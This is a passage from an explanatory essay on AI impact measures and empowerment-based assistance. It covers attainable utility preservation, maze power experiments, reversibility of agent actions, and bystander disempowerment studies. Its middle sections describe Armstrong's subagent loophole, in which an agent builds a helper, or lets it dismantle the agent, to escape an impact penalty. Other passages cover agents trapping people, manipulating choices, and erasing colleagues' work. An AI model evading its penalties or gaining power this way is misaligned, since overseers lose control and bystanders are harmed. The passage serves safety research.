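Even where the agent returns the key, the penalty doesn't depend on the person's loss. If the person has a spare key that they never use, the agent's penalty is still 11%, although the person loses nothing. If the agent already has the key when it is switched on, keeping the key incurs no penalty under the starting-state and inaction baselines either.

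Another possible fix is to add an auxiliary goal about the person, such as a point for every step they spend in the back room. If the person walks in whenever the door is open, an agent with the key can earn these points by opening the door. Its attainable utility for this goal therefore stays high as long as it keeps the key, even if it never opens the door.

On AXRP, Turner suggested another definition of doing nothing for worlds where the main danger is breakage. The agent would compare its actions with a default policy that maximises its power, meaning its average ability to pursue random goals. Filan thought maintaining power might be a better default than maximising it. Turner agreed, but expected an agent using either default to stop the sushi from leaving the belt. Neither default would help in the storeroom, where an agent has slightly more power with the key in its hand than on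 the hook.

### A human and an AI in a maze

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, measured the power of a simulated human and a simulated AI in the same maze of 31 cells, which allows a direct test of whether the two rise and fall together. He first trained the human alone on many random goals. He then froze the human's behaviour and trained the AI against it on random goals unrelated to the human's. Harris defined each party's power at a given pair of positions as the value it could expect from there, averaged over the goals.

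The AI and the human could pass through each other, so neither could physically block the other. The human still had less power when the AI stood at a junction, where the AI had more ways to go. The AI's power hardly depended on where the human stood. Across all 961 pairs of positions, the AI's power and the human's were negatively correlated. An agent that monitored only its own power in this maze would have learned very little about the human's.

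Harris then ruled that the two couldn't occupy the same cell. When both looked only a short way ahead, they did better apart and the conflict between them became milder, but it became worse when both looked far ahead. The AI now had the most power in positions where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had little power there.

This suggests how the penalties would work in such a maze, though Harris didn't test them. A penalty on losses alone would let the AI move into a blocking position, since its own power would rise. A penalty on any change would discourage the move, but once the AI was there, the stepwise baseline would penalize leaving but not staying, as with the key. Attainable utility preservation adds up changes goal by goal instead of comparing averages, so the size of the effect could differ.

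Harris calls the results existence proofs and says they rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. The human in the maze never adapts to the AI, so the human's measured power reflects how well old habits still work. A person who learned to go around the AI would lose less power. When the two parties had identical goals, their power matched perfectly.

### A helper outside the measurement

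In the storeroom, the penalty left out the person's loss without anyone having to plan it. Stuart Armstrong described how a capable agent could create such a gap on purpose. The agent builds a second machine, called a subagent, which gains the power that the penalty was meant to keep from the agent.

His simplest example, in a post titled *Appendix*, is a world with a long corridor. The agent earns its reward when a robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which stands for becoming very powerful. To keep the agent from doing this, the designers give it an auxiliary goal of reaching a red button that is accessible only by teleporting. The agent's score on this goal depends on its distance from the nearest alcove. If γ = 0.9 and the button is worth 1, the score is 0.73 from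 two moves away and 0.81 from one move away, so approaching an alcove incurs a penalty. With a large enough penalty, the agent zigzags down the corridor, staying two moves from the nearest alcove.

If robot parts are added next to the agent, it can build a helper without changing its own distance from an alcove, so it incurs no penalty. The agent then does nothing for the rest of the episode, which the stepwise baseline never penalizes. The helper walks to an alcove, teleports to the blue button and presses it. Armstrong calculates that the agent does better this way whenever walking to the button would take it at least three turns longer than building the helper.

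The helper's new power to teleport could still affect the agent's score, because the helper might carry the agent to the red button. If the penalty covers only gains in the agent's ability, the helper can avoid it by dismantling the agent. If it covers any change, the helper can promise to take the agent to the red button on request, after a fixed delay. The agent never asks, but the delayed offer keeps its measured ability unchanged.

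In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong extends the argument to other baselines. Inaction rollouts partly close the loophole. If the rollouts assume that the agent does nothing, and the agent really does nothing, the helper can't tell the imagined future from the actual one and has to restrain itself in both. But if the rollouts assume some other policy, the agent can program the helper to preserve the agent's measured abilities only while the agent follows that policy, and to act freely otherwise.

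With the inaction baseline, a penalty on gains in the agent's abilities fails in most cases, because the helper can become stronger while those abilities stay the same. A penalty on losses still works. For example, an agent that has to give its only pair of legs to the helper can no longer reach the red button, so it incurs the penalty unless the helper will still go there on its orders. Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine attainable utility preservation, which tries to limit the agent's power, much more than relative reachability, which tries to make sure the agent keeps enough power.

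The agent has to give up some control in these schemes. If it could order the helper to do anything, the helper's abilities would count as its own and the penalty would apply to them. Armstrong thinks the penalty's general weakness, with or without a helper, is that "the agent can evade it by adding restrictions to its own future actions".

An obvious remedy would be to count the helper's abilities as well. Armstrong objects that designers would then have to define a subagent, and that it would be hard to exclude a boulder rolling past the red button from the definition. The boulder's momentum keeps it from turning towards the button, just as a helper's program might. A commenter made the related argument that a robust measure would probably need detailed information about the world, as judgments of responsibility do. If a couple's son breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on the son's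 age and much else. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a "red herring" and pointing out that simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

He took the subagent problem itself more seriously. Under Armstrong's corridor example, he wrote that the main open challenge in impact measurement was keeping the formal measure of an agent's power consistent with its actual power. He thought this should be solvable because an agent's own power seemed easier to define than human values. On AXRP he described one idea, penalising the agent for becoming much better at its main goal instead of at auxiliary goals, but said he was inclined to think there was no clean way to do it.

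*Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a dilemma that Turner had noticed before he proposed his method. An agent held responsible for everything that happens will try to stop other people from acting, while one held responsible only for its own actions will try to get others to do what it would be blamed for doing itself. Turner switched from measuring effects to measuring abilities to avoid this dilemma, but it returns in the case of the helper in the corridor.

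### Reversible by whom?

Whether an action counts as reversible can depend on who has to undo it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines a side effect as reversible if either the agent or someone else can undo it. By this definition, marks that a robot leaves on a wall are reversible even if removing them takes a painter. The mathematical measures in the previous section are narrower because they count only what the agent itself can get back to.

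Software agents make the difference easy to test, because they work on files that other people also edit. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of such agents into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. An action's class depends on the "principal", the party whose existing authority and recovery tools are being assessed. An action counts as fully restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the principal can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version.

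By these definitions, one action can belong in different classes for different people. Suppose an agent overwrites a shared file and keeps a backup that only it can open. The change is "restorable" for the agent but "hard to recover" for a colleague, who has to ask someone else for the old version.

In their file experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then tried three ways of undoing the edit. The first restored the whole saved copy. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's change. The four test files had plain or international characters and one of two kinds of line ending. They tried each method on each file in four scenarios, for 48 observations in total. The results were the same for all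 four files.

| Scenario | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Later work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Later edit on the same line | Later work erased | File left alone | File left alone |
| No saved copy available | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked |

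Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text, but it erased the later edit in both scenarios that had one. Merging preserved the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph from the agent's change. When the two overlapped, the merge left the file as it was, with both the later edit and the agent's unwanted change still in it, and a person would have to sort them out.

The same thing happened in other tools. In Git, a system for tracking versions of files, the standard undo command steps back one saved change. If a colleague had saved a change after the agent did, the command removed the colleague's change from the current version history and left the agent's in place. In a database, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted the other person's row.

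An agent with a bonus for returning to the starting state would therefore do best by erasing the colleague's work. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline is better here. If the list of states includes the file's text, and the agent couldn't recreate what the colleague wrote, erasing it makes some states unreachable and incurs a penalty. But if the agent first saves a private copy, it can restore the text later, so with γ = 1 the penalty is zero even if the colleague can't access the copy.

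The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. The two authors work at the same small laboratory and wrote the test files themselves, choosing scenarios to test particular claims about recovery. The later edits always came one after another, so nobody was typing while the undo ran. The four files are variations on one test, and the 12 observations without a saved copy repeat only four cases. The recovery methods were part of the test set-up, because the classification software doesn't make backups or merge files.

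Deciding who could undo an action was also difficult when classifying tools. Sufi, helped by an AI system, rated 148 tools that the project had already classified, and only 75 of the ratings matched the earlier ones. The ratings differed partly because of assumptions about who could carry out the recovery.

### When the agent's options are a fair proxy

Defenders of the agent-centred measures can accept most of these examples. Turner's method already assumes the agent can be corrected, and he told Filan that he wouldn't call an agent corrigible just because it uses the method, at least if it is very capable. He had also considered building human review into the baseline. "Doing nothing" would mean pressing a button that asks the engineers to inspect the plan, then waiting a month or two. If they disliked the plan, they would shut the agent down, so a bad plan would give it little power in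 the comparison. When interviewed, he hadn't worked on such schemes for a while.

For everyday breakage, the defence is stronger. Vases, crates and factory machines are things that the agent and the people around it can all use, and damage to them takes options away from everyone. Suppose the person can do anything the agent can, after at most k extra steps to get to where the agent is, and the agent doesn't interfere. Then for any outcome y that doesn't depend on who brings it about,

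R_person(x; y) ≥ γᵏ · R_agent(x; y)

so protecting the agent's reachability also protects the person's. With the key on the hook, this holds in the storeroom. It fails as soon as the agent has the key in its hand, because the agent can now do something that the person can't copy. Passwords, permissions, private backups and physical strength have the same effect.

When a person doesn't share the agent's abilities, the agent's obedience can make up for it, as it does for an operator who can order the agent to open the back room. Filan added, and Turner agreed, that this works best if the person gets things done mainly by using the agent. Whatever the agent builds also has to obey. Turner defined the simplest kind of corrigibility as being able to switch off the agent and its subagents, and the helper in Armstrong's corridor could fail that test even if the agent passes.

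Other people need access of their own, because an obedient agent may obey only one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) reports gridworld experiments in which an assistant that increased one human's empowerment reduced another's influence over the world. The colleague who keeps tools in the back room is in a similar position. If the agent takes orders only from its operator, the colleague can reach those tools only when the operator agrees and is there to give the order. If the key were on the hook, the colleague could get them without the operator's help.

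## The case for preserving the operator's options

Turner avoided measuring people's options because a designer would first have to list what a person can do. Other researchers have tried to measure them in worlds where the list is short or the agent can watch the person act. They reward an assistant for increasing what one person, the operator, can bring about. In the storeroom, such an assistant has a reason to hang up the key, because a key on the hook adds 0.74 bits to the operator's options, whatever the operator plans to do next.

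The more common approach is for the assistant to infer what the person wants, by keeping a list of possible goals and updating their probabilities as it watches the person. This goes wrong when the true goal is missing from the list, or when people don't act the way the assistant's model of them predicts. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls several doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that one. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment has to know what the person can do, but not what they want. It opens both B and C, and leaves A shut because the person is too big for it and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

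Empowerment also lets the person make more of the decisions. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can carry someone to the far end or clear a path. If it clears a path, the person can still stop halfway or turn back.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) explains why preserving a person's options should help with goals the assistant doesn't know. It starts from Turner and colleagues' theorem that, under certain symmetries, most reward functions favour actions that keep more future states available. This tendency is a safety concern when an AI agent keeps those states available for itself. But an assistant that keeps them available for somebody else helps with most of the goals that person might have, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that these include the goal they actually have.

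### Adding a person's empowerment to the reward

Du and colleagues train their assistant on the reward

R(x) = R_task(x) + c · Emp_person(x)

where R_task covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the person's empowerment. In their gridworld, the assistant estimates empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves from the present state. It counts the distinct arrangements of person and blocks that result and takes the logarithm.

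A simulated person in this world tries to walk to a goal cell but is surrounded by blocks they can't move. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know which cell is the goal. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, and the average number of steps in those successful trials.

| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
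|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

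Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant never got stuck this way, but people starting in the centre needed almost twice as many steps with it as with a goal-inference assistant that had a short, correct list of possible goals. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is the better method when such a list exists.

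Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player uses three thrusters to steer a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could override the player's controls. It had access to the player's last 20 inputs but not the location of the landing site. Because positions vary continuously, counting distinct outcomes makes little sense, so they simulated ten random futures and used the variance of the craft's final positions as a substitute for empowerment. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with this variance as a bonus and 50 with one trained without it. Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it.

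The players' impressions were less clear. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that they had enough control averaged 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. In comments, players said the craft was steadier and responded less to left and right commands. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which left the craft more places to go than landing would have but prevented the player from landing.

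### Counting another party's choices

Du and colleagues' method requires a simulator in which the assistant can try out moves. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn from observation alone. They propose three measures of the choice available to the party being helped, which they call the leader:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps.
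- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given the assistant's own actions.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Entropic choice takes the assistant's actions as given because otherwise the assistant could raise the score by moving about unpredictably itself.

All three depend on what the leader tends to do. If a person at a junction goes left half the time and right half the time, their immediate choice is 1 bit. If they go left nine times out of ten, it is 0.47 bits, and if they always go left, it is zero, although the right-hand path is still open. Somebody who knows exactly what they want therefore scores low. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader picks better actions more often but never with certainty, which keeps the score above zero.

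In one of their gridworlds, the leader can reach an apple only while the assistant stands on a switch that holds a door open. The assistant learned to stand there when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choices. In a second world, the door is always open and the apple lies in a dead end. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the assistant blocked the entrance because a dead end offers the leader few choices. With a longer horizon, it stayed out of the way. The method from *AvE* showed the opposite pattern, leaving the path clear when it looked one step ahead and blocking it when it looked three or twelve steps ahead.

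Larger tests gave better results. In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to eat it. An assistant trained only to increase the leader's immediate choice became about as useful as one that earned a reward for every apple. In a game of tag, three assistants learned to shield the leader from pursuers, and did so better than assistants that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the leader is rarely caught, which gives assistants that share its reward little to learn from, while its amount of choice changes at every step. The leaders were all programs, and in both games the assistant's reward was calculated directly from the leader's policy, which an assistant would normally have to estimate.

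### Learning the estimate from experience

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace simulated futures with an estimate that neural networks learn from experience. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program stores the states and both parties' actions.
2. One network learns to match a state and both actions with the future state that followed, and to tell that future from others in the store. A second network learns the same task without seeing the person's action.
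3. The difference between the two networks' scores becomes the assistant's reward.
4. The assistant improves its policy on this reward.

With a_H for the person's action, a_R for the assistant's and s⁺ for the later state, the reward approximates

log [P(s⁺ | s, a_H, a_R) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R)]

up to a constant. If a certain future follows this particular action 80% of the time, but follows the person's actions only 20% of the time overall, the ratio is 4 and the reward is 2 bits. If the person's action makes no difference, the reward is zero. Averaging over time gives effective empowerment, so the assistant learns to bring about situations where what the person does matters.

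Myers and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in an awkwardly laid out kitchen. In place of a person, they used a program trained to imitate recorded play.

| Kitchen | Learned empowerment | Inferred reward | Method from *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
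| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The learned estimate performed best in all three kitchens, but the methods it was compared with were weak. An assistant acting at random beat the *AvE* method in all three kitchens and reward inference in two. The learned estimate outperformed the random assistant by 21% to 40%.

Myers and colleagues also prove what they believe is the first formal link between a person's empowerment and their success. For γ close enough to 1, the reward a person earns, averaged over possible goals, is at least a constant times the square root of their effective empowerment. The proof assumes that the goals are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that the person picks better actions more often than worse ones. Because the bound applies to the average, it may not hold for a particular goal. Myers and colleagues give the example of a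 family whose decision to have a child limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that counted only the lost destinations would try to dissuade them from having the child.

### Assistants built on language models

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants, which suggest code that the programmer accepts or rejects. Programmers complain that these assistants start well and then go on to write the wrong thing. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

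The training data needs no ratings from users. The method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the next words of code were. It keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and the assistant learns to suggest that continuation. If the threshold is 0.80 and the next four words have probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, the running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

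The link to empowerment is loose. Ellis and colleagues show that the uncertainty of the programmer's next word limits how much that word can influence the rest of the program. Predictable words therefore have little influence, and the programmer loses little by not typing them. But an unpredictable word may not matter either, for example when it is an arbitrary variable name.

In tests with a simulated programmer on 554 competition problems, the method more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative when the assistant was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Eighteen people then worked on a coding problem with two assistants, without knowing which was which.

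| | Trained for empowerment | Untrained, suggestions capped at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People may have preferred the assistant simply because it interrupted less often and its suggestions were about half as long. The simulated tests are partly evidence against this, since an assistant limited to ten tokens had a similar share of its suggestions accepted but produced fewer working programs. The study with people also used a far lower threshold, about 0.06, so those suggestions went well beyond the obvious. The training programs came from another language model, not from human programmers.

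Other researchers have begun to measure whether chatbots leave people in control. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants support a person's capacity to shape their own future, for example by asking clarifying questions, and reports that this can conflict with training models to follow instructions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations and found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. A developer who trains on ratings could therefore reduce people's control without meaning to, which is a reason to measure control directly. The finding also means that the preferences of 18 programmers after 15 minutes with each assistant are weak evidence about longer use.

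The same mathematics can be applied to the agent instead of the user. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how much influence an AI agent has over its own surroundings, and finds that this correlates closely with how well the agent does its tasks. An agent could score highly on that measure while its user can do less and less.

### Non-obstruction

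The assistant that blocked the dead end increased the leader's measured choice while making the leader's goal unreachable. Turner proposed a condition in 2020 that rules this out. He called an AI non-obstructive for a set S of goals if switching it on leaves the person no worse off for any goal in S:

V_person(on; P) ≥ V_person(off; P) for every goal P in S

V_person(on; P) is how well the person can expect to do if they switch the AI on and then act as they would if P were their goal. The AI follows the same policy for every P, because it doesn't know which goal the person actually has.

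The storeroom example shows what the condition permits. Each agent below sorts the shelves in whatever order the operator asks for, and the invented numbers give the operator's chance of achieving each goal.

| Operator's goal | Agent off | Agent keeps the key | Agent hangs up the key | Agent hangs up the key and always lets a colleague in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the shelves by size | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
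| Sort the shelves by colour | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fetch a tool from the back room | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Keep a colleague out of the back room | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent that keeps the key improves three of the four goals and raises the average from 0.58 to 0.75, but it obstructs the operator, who can no longer fetch a tool. The agent that only hangs up the key passes for all four goals. An agent that also lets the colleague in passes if S contains only the first three goals and fails if S contains the fourth.

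Manipulation counts as obstruction too. In Turner's example, someone asks an AI which shoes to buy and ends up with blue ones whatever they wanted beforehand. The other shoes are still available, but for most preferences the person could have had, the result is worse than it would have been without the advice.

The condition is weak in some respects. A pocket calculator satisfies it for ordinary goals, and one commenter thought designers should ask for an AI that makes things better, not just one that makes nothing worse. Using "off" as the baseline can also mislead. If people were about to lose everything anyway, even a deadly AI would leave them no worse off. The same problem might arise if people who failed to start one AI would start another just like it. Turner suggested comparing instead with what the designers could achieve by their own efforts in, say, a month.

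He presented non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what designers want, not as a training method. The only work he knew of that directly tried to increase what people can attain was Du and colleagues' assistance method.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies have to settle who the operator is, because several parties direct the same model. OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* in October 2026, and its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the rules around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers who build on the model direct it within them, and users direct it within what the developers allow. A developer can therefore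 deliberately reduce a user's options.

Third parties give no orders under this scheme, but the value OpenAI calls "care" includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. Models should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. OpenAI already asked for extra care with irreversible actions in the 2025 version, and it added to that guidance that a model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

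Anthropic's constitution, from January 2026, is closer to a description of character. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that use its platform, then users, though not as a strict ranking. Businesses may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It should be more willing to stop and ask a human before a potentially destructive action, when the delay is most likely to be worth it. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that Claude must also never "kill or disempower" humanity, whoever asks.

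Both companies give priority to the people instructing their models, then limit what those people can ask for. Neither company tells its models to maximise anybody's options.

### Power over other people

The limits are there because an operator's options include power over others. Suppose the storeroom's operator can reach all ten cells and can also decide whether a colleague spends the day in the front room or the back. If outcomes include the colleague's location, their number doubles to 20, and the operator's empowerment rises from 3.32 to 4.32 bits. Control over the colleague adds one bit, more than the 0.74 bits the operator gets from access to the back room. An assistant trained on this measure has a reason to help the operator get that control.

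Myers and colleagues themselves write that practitioners must take care over whose empowerment they maximise, given how unequally people have held power in the past. They also point out that changing one sign in the formula produces an agent that minimises a person's empowerment, and that somebody could use such an agent against political opponents.

One reply is to leave harmful goals out of the set. Turner imagines an AI that lets people correct it only if it knows they don't want to maximise torture, and he thinks we would probably still call it corrigible. But then somebody has to decide which goals are harmful, and measuring options was appealing partly because nobody had to judge goals. Fixed prohibitions like Anthropic's avoid case-by-case judgement, but they cover catastrophes and wouldn't help a colleague who can't access their tools.

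Designers could also count other people's options alongside the operator's. In Heitzig and Potham's proposed formula, a person's weight falls towards zero as their power grows, so making an already powerful operator stronger adds almost nothing to the agent's reward. An agent built this way would not put its operator first, and a customer might not want to pay for it.

A more modest version of the operator-centred view avoids part of the problem. An agent that protects its operator's options doesn't have to enlarge all of them. If the operator asks it to stand guard at the back-room door and it refuses, they can still try to keep the colleague out themselves, exactly as they could with the agent switched off. The refusal satisfies non-obstruction for all four goals in the table. An assistant that maximises empowerment has no such freedom, because every option it declines to add lowers its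 score.

Refusal prevents harm only when somebody makes a request that the agent can recognise as harmful. In Yang and colleagues' gridworlds, nobody asked the assistant to harm anyone, but helping one user reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the set-up.

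## What happens to a bystander when an assistant serves one user

The range of 27% to 96% covers two kinds of assistant, and neither kind's reward included the bystander. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, a measure of the user's options, disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of the layouts. Assistants that tried to get the user to a particular goal disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96%. The worst results therefore came from assistants that didn't measure anyone's options.

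Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington ran these tests in Disempower-Grid, an open-source set of gridworlds. Earlier work on empowerment had studied an assistant alone with the person it helped, but a robot in a home or hospital will also meet relatives, nurses and other patients. The three researchers first described the problem in a 2025 conference abstract about caregiving, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*. They published the full paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, in November 2025 and have since revised it as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They call the operator the "user" and a third party a "bystander".

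### Losing control without losing places to go

Let J_B(π) be the empowerment the bystander can expect to have during an episode if the assistant follows policy π. An assistant with policy π_A disempowers the bystander if

J_B(π_A) < J_B(π_ref)

where π_ref is the policy of a reference assistant that acts at random. In one test in the first version of the study, a layout counted only if the user's empowerment had also risen during training, which excluded assistants that were simply bad for everyone.

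Empowerment can fall to zero while every place a person might want to be stays reachable. Suppose an automatic wheelchair takes a patient back and forth between the ward and the garden on a fixed timetable and ignores the joystick. The patient is certain to be in each place sooner or later, so with γ = 1 both have a reachability of 1. But at three o'clock the patient will be in the garden whatever they do with the joystick, so their actions carry no information about where they will be, and their empowerment is zero. If the chair instead picked one of the two places at random every hour, there would be one bit of uncertainty about the patient's location, but empowerment would still be zero because the joystick wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. If the joystick worked, the patient's empowerment would be one bit.

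Disempower-Grid contains a similar case, in which the assistant can freeze the bystander for four time steps. If γ = 0.99, the delay reduces each of the bystander's reachabilities by about 4% (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96), but the bystander's empowerment over the next three steps drops to zero. Which measure is more sensible depends on how often the assistant freezes the bystander. A single short interruption is a nuisance, but a person whom the assistant freezes repeatedly has lost control of their day, even if they eventually get everywhere.

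### When one person's gain is another's loss

Yang and colleagues prove that an assistant disempowers a bystander when it systematically chooses actions that increase the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense. Stated this way, the theorem sounds almost tautological. How much it adds depends on what it assumes about the other effects of the assistant's actions.

A simplified version shows the structure. Let ΔU be the change in the user's empowerment compared with the reference assistant, and ΔB the change in the bystander's. Suppose that

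ΔB = −κ · ΔU + b, with |b| ≤ δ

Here κ (kappa) is the amount the bystander loses per unit of the user's gain, and b is an offset, the part of the bystander's change that does not depend on the user's gain. The offset can help or hurt the bystander by at most δ, so the bystander must lose whenever the user's gain, ΔU, is greater than δ/κ.

With κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the bystander is guaranteed to lose whenever the user gains more than 0.4 bits, and if the user gains one bit, the bystander loses between 0.3 and 0.7 bits. With δ = 0.6, a one-bit gain for the user no longer guarantees a loss, because the bystander could end up anywhere from 1.1 bits worse off to 0.1 bits better off.

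The argument therefore depends mostly on the bound on the offset. The bound excludes, by assumption, an assistant that opens a second door for the bystander while freeing the user. There is no reason to accept the bound in a building with plenty of doors. The theorem shows what follows when people's options conflict, but not how often they conflict.

The clearest conflict is at a bottleneck, such as a hallway one cell wide where only one person or robot can pass at a time. If the assistant keeps it free for the user, the bystander has to wait, and κ is positive for a physical reason. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that disempowerment requires a bottleneck and doesn't occur in every arrangement of walls.

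Even at a bottleneck, the assistant may be able to help the user without harming the bystander. In the first layout, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander is in a hallway. The assistant learns to push a box to the right, which frees the user but blocks the bystander's way out of the hallway. Stepping aside and leaving the box alone would have helped the user just as much.

Suppose the assistant can help the user by stepping aside or by pushing the box, and either action increases the user's reachable cells from one to eight, a gain of three bits. The bystander starts with eight reachable cells and keeps them all if the assistant steps aside, but keeps only two if it pushes the box. So ΔU is 3 in both cases, while ΔB is either 0 or −2. The smallest offset that fits both cases is δ = 1, with κ = 1/3, and the guarantee then applies only to gains of more than three bits. The user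 gains exactly three, so the theorem doesn't predict the bystander's loss. Both actions help the user equally, and nothing in the assistant's reward favours the one that leaves the bystander unharmed.

### The generated layouts

For the revised study, a program generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, each with the user trapped at the start and the bystander able to reach their goal. The program places walls at random, puts the user in a cell with few open neighbours, and blocks the adjacent cells with boxes. It then chooses a start for the bystander and a goal for each person, and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. It discards any layout in which the bystander can't reach their goal at the start.

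The user and the bystander are both programs that plan a path to their own goals. Each gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, regardless of what the other does, so they aren't competing. The assistant learns by trial and error over 25,000 episodes of 50 steps each, using the same algorithm as the SafeLife agents.

The assistants have four levels of ability. The weaker ones have a body on the grid and can move only the boxes next to them. The stronger ones have no body and can move any box to a neighbouring free cell, and the strongest can also freeze the bystander.

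| | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant makes the user likelier to reach their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Does it know the user's goal? | No | Yes |
| Layouts with a disempowered bystander, lowest rate | 27% | 49% |
| Layouts with a disempowered bystander, highest rate | 56% | 96% |

The second column represents goal inference. In the experiment, the assistant in this column has information about the user's goal, so wrong guesses can't explain its results. The bystander still loses out more often, even though the assistant helps the user with the right goal.

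One plausible reason is that once the user can reach the goal, an assistant with a single target has no reason to care where the boxes end up. An assistant that counts the user's options has some reason to keep the whole grid clear, and the bystander can use the same grid. If this is right, counting the user's options gives the bystander some accidental protection.

The two ranges overlap, so the objective isn't the only factor. The revised paper concludes that disempowerment depends strongly on the assistant's objective and ability, not just on the layout.

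*When Empowerment Disempowers* presented the problem as a warning about goal-agnostic objectives, which don't refer to anyone's particular goals. It argued that these objectives can look safe with one person present but become misaligned with several. That is still true, but the later numbers don't support a return to goal-based objectives. A designer who replaced the empowerment reward with a perfect reading of what the user wants could easily make things worse for everyone else.

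### Four ways to lose

The assistants reduce the bystander's empowerment in four ways. The simplest is to occupy the cell that the bystander is trying to reach. This is a complete failure for the bystander, but it barely lowers measured empowerment because, as with the supervisor's off-switch in the storeroom, losing one crucial cell counts no more than losing any other. The percentages in the table are based on falls in empowerment, so they are a poor guide to how often bystanders failed to get what they wanted.

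Building a bottleneck does more damage, as with the box in the hallway. Yang and colleagues also tested whether a weaker assistant would be safer by comparing one that could push and pull boxes with one that could only push. The push-only assistant helped the user less but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree, and it couldn't undo a bad push.

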